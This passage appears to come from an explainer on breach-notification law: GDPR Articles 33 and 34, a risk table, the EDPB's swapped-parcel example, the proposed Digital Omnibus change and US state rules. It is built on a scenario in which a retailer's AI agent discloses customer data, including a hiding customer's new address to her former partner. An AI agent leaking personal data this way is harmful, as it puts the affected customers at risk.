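Under the GDPR, an accidental disclosure by an agent can be a personal data breach even if nobody attacked the system. Article 33 requires the retailer to notify its data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The retailer may send the facts it has and supply the rest later. Article 34 requires it to tell the affected customers without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

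| What the agent disclosed | Likely risk | Notify the regulator? | Notify the customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's delivery day, to Ben | Very low | No | No |
| Anna's new address, to a former partner she is hiding from | High | Yes | Yes, immediately |
| The names, addresses, phone numbers and orders of 50,000 customers, to an unknown outsider | Probably high, because criminals could use them for fraud | Yes | Yes |

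The retailer can't use the number of records alone to decide whether to report a breach, because one address can matter more than a thousand delivery dates. It must also document every breach, including those it doesn't report. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's regulators, gives an example much like the swapped parcels, in which a shop sent two customers each other's shoes and packing slips. The board considered the risk low enough that the shop had to record the breach but not report it.

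If the leak happened at the company that runs the language model, that company must inform the retailer without undue delay. The retailer still has to assess the risk and notify the regulator itself.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would require a report to the regulator only when a breach is likely to pose a high risk, and would extend the deadline to 96 hours. The current 72-hour deadline applies until the EU adopts a final text.

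In the US, a business's duty to notify customers of a breach depends on the state where each customer lives. Like California's rule on lawsuits, state notification laws generally cover only listed kinds of data, such as a name with a social security number, and often leave out delivery addresses and orders. Since January 2026, California has required businesses to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach of covered data, with limited exceptions.
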